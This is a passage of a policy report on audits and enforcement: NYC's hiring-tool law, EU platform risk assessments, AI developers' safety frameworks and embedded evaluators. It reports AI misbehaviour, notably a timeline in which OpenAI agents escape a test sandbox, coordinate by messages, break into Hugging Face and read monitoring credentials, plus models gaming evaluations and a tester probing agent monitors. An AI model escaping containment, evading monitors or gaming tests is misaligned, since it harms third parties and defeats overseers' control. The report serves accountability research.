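The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York City jobs in order to comply. This may be a real effect of the law, but it would not show up in a count of audit reports.

The study took place only a few months after enforcement began, and its sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates. The students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies. But a longer search also found few audits. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find, and by November 2024 they had 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report found that more than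 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

Of the 386 published impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. That is suspiciously few, because auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had withdrawn a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Wright and colleagues asked why but got no answer, and the employer may have just stopped using the tool. Still, a lawyer could reasonably advise a client that breaking Local Law 144 is less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination suit. Arlen described the same problem for companies that monitor themselves.

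### What the auditors could leave out

Local Law 144 specifies the calculation, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may exclude some historical data, such as data from a particular period, if the employer discloses the choice.

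Missing demographic data can change an audit's result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84, while another 50 applicants do not state their sex. If the tool advanced 15 of 25 men and eight of 25 women in that group, the ratio for all applicants would be 0.77. The published audit would show the tool above the four-fifths line when it was below it. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often change which side of the line a tool fell on. They also criticise audits that used test data instead of data on an employer's real applicants, and measures that do not match how employers use the tools.

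Some auditors agree that the law requires too little. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe its tests as a minimum and identify problems with the data requirements, the groups covered and the metrics. They work for Eticas, a company that sells auditing software and would gain from a stricter law, but their criticisms largely match the academics'.

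Even finding last year's audit can be difficult. The city keeps no public collection of the reports, and Gerchick and colleagues noticed employers and auditors overwriting old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared before the team could verify its figures.

### One problem or seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mostly in response to complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement ineffective.

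The department examined 32 companies' published bias audits and identified one breach, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and identified at least 17 potential breaches, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The potential breaches concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Nobody has established that all 17 broke the law. The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so they were among the most cooperative in the city, and the comparison does not cover employers that posted no audit.

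The department had a formal workbook for checking audits and could consult the city's technology office, but according to the Comptroller, it used neither when it assessed possible violations.

The complaints system worked badly too. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's general helpline with test complaints about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department had cited the small number of complaints as if it were informative. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga, then the department's head, told the City Council that it had not received a significant number of complaints. Mayuga also said that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and that the city had given it no new resources when the law passed.

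In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread breaches and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to route and track complaints properly, consult the technology office, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the software. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, set up a way to find breaches without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Those refusals leave null compliance almost entirely unaddressed, because applicants rarely know what software an employer used or how much the software influenced the decision.

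Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has been the department's commissioner since early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division that can support complex investigations. In the autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The City Council has also ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, in *Local Law 25 of 2026*. The department now has much more capacity to enforce Local Law 144, but the same staff must also handle pricing and subscriptions, and employers still decide whether their own software is covered.

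### The European chain of duties

The DSA leaves platforms much less room to decide that they are exempt. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Services must publish their user numbers, and the European Commission designates those that meet the threshold. Zalando and Amazon challenged their designations in court, and both lost at first instance in 2025.

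Under Articles 34 to 42, a platform must assess the "systemic risks" of its service at least once a year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. The platform must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it identifies. An outside auditor then examines whether it met these and its other duties under the act.

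The platform must also have a compliance officer who is independent of its operations, reports directly to the management body, and can't be removed without that body's approval. Unless the auditor's opinion is positive, the platform has one month to explain how it will carry out the recommendations or why it won't. It must publish the risk assessment, its mitigation measures, the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the audit. The first platforms had to assess their risks by late August 2023, but the public could not read those assessments until about November 2024. AI developers might release several models during a delay that long.

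Under the DSA, the platform chooses and pays its auditor, as in Illinois, but the independence rules are stricter. The auditor may not sell the platform related services in the year before or after the audit, and may not audit it for more than ten years in a row. The platform must give the auditor access to its premises and all relevant data and answer questions, whereas the Illinois act mentions only "materials".

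### How the auditors graded the platforms

For each duty under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), an auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails one duty out of dozens gets the same overall opinion as one that fails 20. The conclusions on individual duties, and the tests behind them, are therefore more useful to a regulator than the overall opinion. In the first round of audits, the consulting firm FTI gave X, Elon Musk's social network, a negative overall opinion.

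Some auditors in that round also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. Their caution is understandable, because the Commission might later interpret the law differently or rely on evidence the auditors had not seen. But readers then learn nothing from the audit about the points where a regulator suspects a problem. An audit law could prevent this by requiring auditors to report their tests and findings even when they withhold an opinion.

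Before the DSA became law, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021) that platforms could capture the auditors they pay. The Gujarat experiments on auditors who depend on their clients make that a serious concern, though nobody has run a comparable test on platforms. Researchers who read the first audit reports also objected that auditors relied heavily on data and benchmarks supplied by the platforms. For example, the DSA requires "effective" mitigation of risks to public debate but doesn't define how much reduction is enough. If the platform supplies that definition, even a careful auditor can end up certifying only that the company met its own expectations.

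Auditors could fairly reply that they need some benchmark, and that it is better to state it openly. The European rules require auditors to explain their criteria and methods. This lets readers object to a weak benchmark, but only the regulator can replace it.

### The Commission's case against Temu

The Commission doesn't have to accept either the platform's assessment or the auditor's opinion. On 28 May 2026 it fined Temu, a Chinese-owned online marketplace, €200 million for failing to assess properly the risk of illegal products on its site. This was the second DSA fine and the largest up to then, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA*. It was also the first for a poor risk assessment, since the earlier fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and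 researchers' access to data.

The case against Temu concerned the quality of the risk assessment it produced in 2024. In *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission describes three faults. Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence from its own service. It seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. It also did not properly examine how its recommendation system and influencer promotions might spread those products.

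The Commission could prove the second fault because it had collected its own evidence. An independent testing organisation bought products on Temu as an ordinary customer would. A very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and a high percentage of the baby toys posed medium to high safety risks, such as parts that could come off and choke a child. Customs and market surveillance authorities also supplied data. The Commission compared what Temu had predicted with what a shopper received, so it did not need to show that Temu knew its estimate was wrong or to trace an injury to a particular sale.

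Temu called the fine disproportionate. According to Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks*, it said the decision concerned its first assessment under the DSA and did not reflect its current systems, and that it had since strengthened its risk assessment and user protection. A first attempt under a new law deserves some allowance, but even under an older law, a company that used no evidence from its own site would have had trouble noticing how bad the problem was.

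The case was also slow, with the Commission taking nearly 19 months to reach a decision after opening proceedings in October 2024. On 26 October 2026 it accepted Temu's plan to correct the faults, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Temu must base its analysis on its own platform, use reliable metrics to test whether its measures reduce the risk, and examine how sellers exploit its features. It has four months to carry out the plan, so as of December 2026 it is too early to tell whether the new assessment is better. A separate interim assessment covers the six months to 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan* (2026).

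Three weeks after accepting the plan, the Commission turned from Temu's assessment to its conduct, provisionally finding the company's product checks, moderation and penalties for sellers ineffective (*Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 17 November). The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) reports that Temu classed toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but did not prioritise them for physical checks, an example of paper compliance. Temu required test reports for only a tiny share of products, often did not check those reports, and often did not act on the results of spot checks. If the Commission confirms these findings, it can fine Temu up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

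### Other platforms' assessments

The Commission has also questioned other platforms' risk assessments besides Temu's. In June 2025, it made a preliminary finding that AliExpress, another marketplace, had underestimated the risk of illegal products by failing to account for how few resources it gave to moderation. In February 2026, it provisionally found that TikTok had not properly assessed the harm from addictive features such as endless scrolling, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long children used the app at night. TikTok rejected that description of its service. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that proceedings against Meta have also examined how the company builds and justifies its risk assessments.

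An earlier TikTok case was much quicker because the question was whether an assessment existed at all. In April 2024, the company launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April over TikTok's failure to assess the risks before the launch and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them within days, and in August it made a binding commitment not to bring them back. The Commission imposed no fine, but it had a clear breach to act on because TikTok was required to assess the app before launching it.

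### What AI regulators can take from these laws

The American AI laws largely avoid New York City's problem of deciding who is covered, because computing power and revenue are easier to check than how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. Large developers will also have to register with the authorities in New York and Illinois. But null compliance can still occur within a covered company. If a developer sends no incident report for a year, the state cannot tell whether no incident occurred, monitoring missed one, or staff decided that an event did not meet the definition.

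A regulator could reduce this doubt by requiring developers to file a signed statement even when they have nothing to report. Every quarter, the developer would confirm that it had no reportable incidents and state how many serious alerts it had investigated and how many it had judged to fall outside the definition. Failing to file would be a breach in itself, and the regulator could check a sample of the borderline cases.

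New York City specifies the formula for its audits but not the data to use, while the DSA requires a broad assessment without specifying what counts as good enough. Illinois is closer to the DSA, since its auditors will mostly measure a developer against the developer's own framework. The Temu decision suggests a minimum standard that would not require the state to choose a developer's tests. A developer should use evidence from its own models and internal use, and its estimates should hold up when compared with independent tests. It should also examine how its product design could make a danger worse, such as by letting a model run code or send messages without review.

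Government officials still have to read the results critically. Illinois will receive redacted audit reports on highly complex software, and its emergency management agency may have little experience reviewing such audits. The state could at least keep every report in one public archive, so that a developer can't replace an old report unnoticed. It could also pay a second body to re-examine a few reports each year and publish how many problems the agency missed. The New York Comptroller's staff did roughly this with 32 companies.

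## What AI developers' documents and outside reviews show

Illinois's audits can be only as strict as the developers' own frameworks. Many of these frameworks originated in the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, where companies promised to publish how they would manage the most serious risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had kept this promise.

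### How twelve frameworks scored

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from established practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. Each score could range from 0%, for a framework that did not mention the subject, to 100%. A firm promise earned more than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The researchers published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

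Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 16%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall is therefore in commitments that at least one competitor had already made.

These percentages look worse than they are, because the researchers deliberately chose a standard that no AI company was expected to meet yet. The ranking also depends on what is measured. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which assesses much more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Their findings about missing commitments are more reliable than their ranking, since anyone can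 check whether a document mentions a subject.

Several of those gaps concern detection. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of danger not already on its list. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit, meaning employees who check other departments' work and report outside the usual chain of command. A zero means that the company's framework gives internal auditors no role in AI risk, though a large listed company will usually have them for its accounts. At TD Bank, internal auditors at least noticed that the monitoring software used an outdated list of countries. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail.

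Anthropic had also promised to commission an outside review about once a year, but only of procedural compliance. A reviewer could confirm that the company ran its tests on schedule without assessing whether the tests would have detected any risks.

The scores are already out of date for some companies. They cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, but Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026. Google DeepMind also has a 2026 version of its framework, while researchers writing in September 2026 still cited OpenAI's 2025 text. Anthropic also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored the older policy because it was more comprehensive, but a prosecutor might have to use the compliance framework instead. If that document counts as Anthropic's framework under SB 53, a promise that appears only in the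 Responsible Scaling Policy may not be enforceable as part of the framework.

### Which promises an outsider could prove broken

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's policy that its evaluations will be "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate" and Google DeepMind's statement that it also uses outside evaluations "as appropriate". No record could prove a breach of either commitment, because a company that invites no outside testers can say it judged outside testing inappropriate, and the quoted wording does not require it to record its reasons.

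OpenAI's commitment to have outsiders evaluate its models "when available and feasible" is slightly easier to test. If a qualified evaluator offered to examine a model before release and OpenAI refused without a practical reason, their correspondence would be decent evidence of a breach. OpenAI could still argue that the launch date made the evaluation infeasible, and a prosecutor would then need its internal messages about the schedule.

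Meta says it does "threat modelling to develop threat scenarios" for every catastrophic outcome listed in its framework. An auditor can therefore ask to see the scenarios for each outcome, and if any outcome had none, Meta would not have done what it said. The auditor would still have to judge whether the scenarios were realistic.

The frameworks' wording is least useful on escalation. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies avoided committing to major steps such as pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. If minutes show that the chief executive overruled a head of safety's objection to a release, but the framework never said whose approval the release needed, the minutes are evidence of a disagreement but not of a breach.

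Outsiders can detect some breaches without internal records. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing those results. The study also found that xAI removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in a draft of its framework from the final version of August 2025. Grok 4 scored above the draft thresholds on hacking tests. Under SB 53, a large developer would now at least have to explain such a deletion publicly.

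Better wording would solve only part of the problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that people are discussing how to verify and audit safety claims before companies have made claims precise enough to check. No settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on a company's alignment benchmarks may have learned to game them in training. A developer could therefore keep a specific promise to run a test and learn little from the result.

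The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), governments' main scientific review of AI safety, notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. It also describes most of the industry's risk management as voluntary.

### What reviewers found when they looked inside

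Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models through the same kind of remote connection that paying customers use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught that summer's most serious known incident, in which OpenAI models escaped their restrictions during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The danger arose long before there was a finished model. It also depended on OpenAI's controls as much as on the models, and an evaluator can't examine those controls by sending a model questions. Apollo Research sells monitoring software and does this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face case is strong evidence for it.

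Some reviewers work from a developer's own documents. Anthropic publishes reports in which it argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and it shares fuller versions with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) had the same kind of access when it reviewed a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, so it could judge what the public version left out.

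In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and poorly framed, with answer options that were too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. It also said that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it automated all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of METR's own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

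Read alone, that last sentence makes the review look like an endorsement. The criticism of the evidence matters more to a regulator, because although METR agreed with the developer's conclusion, the method used to reach it might well give the wrong answer for a stronger model.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Such uncertainty is a weakness of any framework built on thresholds. The developer usually decides when a model has crossed one, and here a reviewer with extensive private data could only call it plausible. An attorney general would struggle to prove a violation on that basis.

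The most direct test of a risk detection process so far took place in March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past some of the systems that monitor its AI agents. The tester found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about, according to Charnock and colleagues. They describe the exercise as the first embedded assessment at a frontier developer, meaning one in which outsiders get access like an employee's, usually on site. That one person could find these gaps in three weeks suggests that such assessments are well worth funding. But a list of vulnerabilities doesn't show how many actual incidents the monitoring had missed, and the exercise covered only part of the system.

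A second embedded team, from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, faced more obstacles during its six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. The team could not question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. It had so much material to review that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. An investigator who arrives after an incident needs complete logs and the model as it was at the time, and a developer that had agreed to the access beforehand could prepare both.

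METR also reviewed four companies together for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies approved what METR disclosed and could withdraw without any announcement, and METR acknowledged its own interest in staying on good terms with them. METR says redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. That is reassuring about the four companies that took part, but it gives no information about whether another company quietly withdrew after looking at the terms or at its own monitoring.

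### What assessors may now see and publish

Embedded assessment became company policy in the autumn of 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised it. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company and know how tests can go wrong, for example because a model pretends to share its developer's aims. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and desk space and can use internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

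OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI presents their work as part of what it promised under the White House accord, which sets a deadline of 31 December for hiring an outside auditor. The terms differ for each assessor. Apollo Research describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of the rest in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

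| Assessor | Subject and length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, as a continuing arrangement | Six people with employee-like access | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer and whether safeguards would notice; four months | Six people; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
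| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, agreed only provisionally | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour; six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more | OpenAI may ask for redactions; no results on models used only internally |
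| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | Embedded researchers using Goodfire's own software | Some findings, but the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Only the METR team at Anthropic has access close to an employee's. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to that. But it has secured the right to report which extra access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions, so a refusal itself becomes evidence. OpenAI isn't paying Transluce for the work beyond providing computing power, equipment and space, but it does approve the individual staff members.

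Goodfire's role differs from that of the other outside groups. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's research may make OpenAI's models safer, but a regulator should not count it as an audit, because Goodfire is mainly there to help the people whose work an auditor would check.

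The ban on publishing results about internal-only models covers the models the public knows least about. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody above management will read them. The findings might also reach the state, because SB 53's internal-use summaries must cover "any assessment" of the risk, and that phrase does not obviously exclude an outsider's assessment. If Transluce found such a risk in an internal model, OpenAI would struggle to justify omitting it from its next summary.

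Redaction already limits what outside reviewers can publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but Anthropic removed nothing. It was a fairly light review of a single document. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed two weeks later and drew on far more private data. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

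That is a respectable reason, particularly when the subject is how to speed up AI research. But METR says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement on points where other experts might have disagreed. METR did what it could by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A public authority with secure premises could read the withheld evidence, though Illinois has not given its agency that right.

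Developers also want time before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include a period for fixing the problems assessors find. The November agreements let OpenAI ask for publication to be delayed. A short delay makes sense for a monitoring flaw that an attacker, or a model that reads about it, could exploit. But without a fixed limit, a developer could keep a finding private until the model is obsolete. Software security has a similar problem, and many researchers in that field publish after 90 days whether or not the company has fixed the flaw.

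Charnock and colleagues recommend much more than either company has fully put in place. They want continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, a stated reason whenever a developer refuses a request, and escalation of serious unresolved problems to the board and eventually to government. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. A six-week pilot is a reasonable start, but it is too short to show whether a company fixes what the assessor finds. Because both sides know the dates in advance, it also may not reflect an ordinary week.

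### Whether staff can speak to assessors

Employees can know which alerts people have stopped taking seriously, which documents and logs do not show. The rules about talking to employees are the tightest part of OpenAI's arrangement. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not yet on the list.

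Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns in these conversations unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. The rule has some merit, because an employee may be mistaken and an attestation turns an informal remark into a statement the company is accountable for, possibly under California's ban on misleading statements. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. But an employee who wants to report that a manager ignored a warning has to do so through a process the company controls, and may therefore decide not to.

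The risk to employees became a public issue on 9 October, when OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". This was five weeks before the company announced its assessors. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

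The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face incident. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. When the November terms appeared, Korbak called the earlier promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning.

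Neither side has published enough to establish what happened. "Manner" could cover anything from sending confidential files through an insecure channel, which most employers would punish, to giving an assessor an honest answer that a manager disliked. The messages, the policy at the time and the written terms of METR's access would probably show what happened, and OpenAI holds most of those records.

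Other employees have to decide what to tell an assessor without knowing which account is right. If OpenAI's account is right, employees can get into serious trouble for misjudging a confidentiality rule while doing assigned work, and if the researchers' account is right, they can get into trouble just for being candid. Either belief would make a sensible person say less, and the assessor would have no way of noticing what was left out.

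A developer could reduce this fear by giving staff the assessor's terms of access in writing, with a promise not to punish anyone for answering questions within those terms. Unlike most promises in the frameworks, this one would be easy to check against personnel records, but it would still be voluntary. California's legislature could go further by adding outside assessors to the people to whom AI developers' employees may safely report a danger.

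## Case report: OpenAI and California's law in 2026

Two disputes over OpenAI in 2026 tested whether SB 53 can be enforced against a developer whose search for risks may have failed. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that its framework required. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI took about a week to notice.

### The Midas Project's complaint

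OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, in early February, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was in effect saying that the model could help someone do serious damage by hacking.

The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, said this rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against the model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI broke its own framework, and the penalty under SB 53 is up to $1 million per violation.

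Both sides accepted the "high" rating but disagreed about whether it alone triggered the safeguards. The Midas Project said it did. OpenAI said the framework required them only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report it published with the model. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

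Even under OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of safety leaders. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

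OpenAI therefore wrote the rule, interpreted it, chose the tests and judged the results. SB 53 allows all of this, but it makes a violation difficult to prove. A prosecutor would have to show that the clause meant what the Midas Project says it meant. If the court preferred OpenAI's reading, the prosecutor would have to prove that the model was autonomous, even though OpenAI itself can't measure autonomy.

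The most useful evidence would be a pre-release record of how the Safety Advisory Group understood the clause. If its January minutes show that the group assumed a "high" cyber rating was sufficient, OpenAI's later explanation would look like an excuse, but if the group was already discussing autonomy as a second condition, OpenAI would have a good defence. SB 53 does not require developers to keep such a record or send it to the state.

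OpenAI also called its explanation a clarification. If it had been a material change to the framework, OpenAI would have had to publish a justification within 30 days. A developer that can narrow a promise by explaining it in another document has little need to amend the promise openly. Contract law partly addresses this problem, because courts often interpret an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. Frameworks are not contracts, but a legislature could apply the same rule to them, which would give developers a reason to write clearly.

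The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public enforcement action over the release appears to have followed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the state accepted OpenAI's reading, found the case too hard to prove or never looked into it.

### Eight weeks of warning signs

The July incident began with a test of the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had reduced or switched off the models' usual safeguards and was running them in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Many copies of the models, running as agents, exchanged messages through an internal software service and exploited flaws in it to get online. They then used exposed credentials and further flaws to break into Hugging Face.

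The dates in the table come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The account of Hugging Face's part in stopping the attack comes from KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training runs leave each other messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team saw examples of both; OpenAI does not say what the team did next |
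| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to the hacking evaluation and the agents' message board; on-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert follows the failure of the internal service | Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service; they took it offline and blocked the known routes |
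| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes the evaluations, and agents get online again within a day | OpenAI's timeline lists no alert |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool raises an alert about unusual account activity at OpenAI | Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |
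| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies compared evidence and connected their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role | |

OpenAI's monitoring produced warnings, but they reached different people, who drew different conclusions. The team that saw the messages in May and the responders who saw them in June each had part of the explanation. But OpenAI says that on 5 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the message board existed or understand how much the communication between agents mattered. General Motors' reports about its ignition switch were scattered in much the same way.

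The decision on 27 June is the most useful for judging the process. The software worked, responders found the source, and someone with authority considered stopping the test. If staff had reported only how many alerts they investigated, this one would have counted as a success. OpenAI's report gives the decision without the responder's reasons, which an outsider would need to find the mistake. The outsider would also need the rule for stopping an evaluation and a way to know that another team had seen the same behaviour a month earlier.

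During the delay on 19 July between the alert and the first attempts to stop the evaluation, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI says this later activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but it could have damaged the company's ability to detect another attack.

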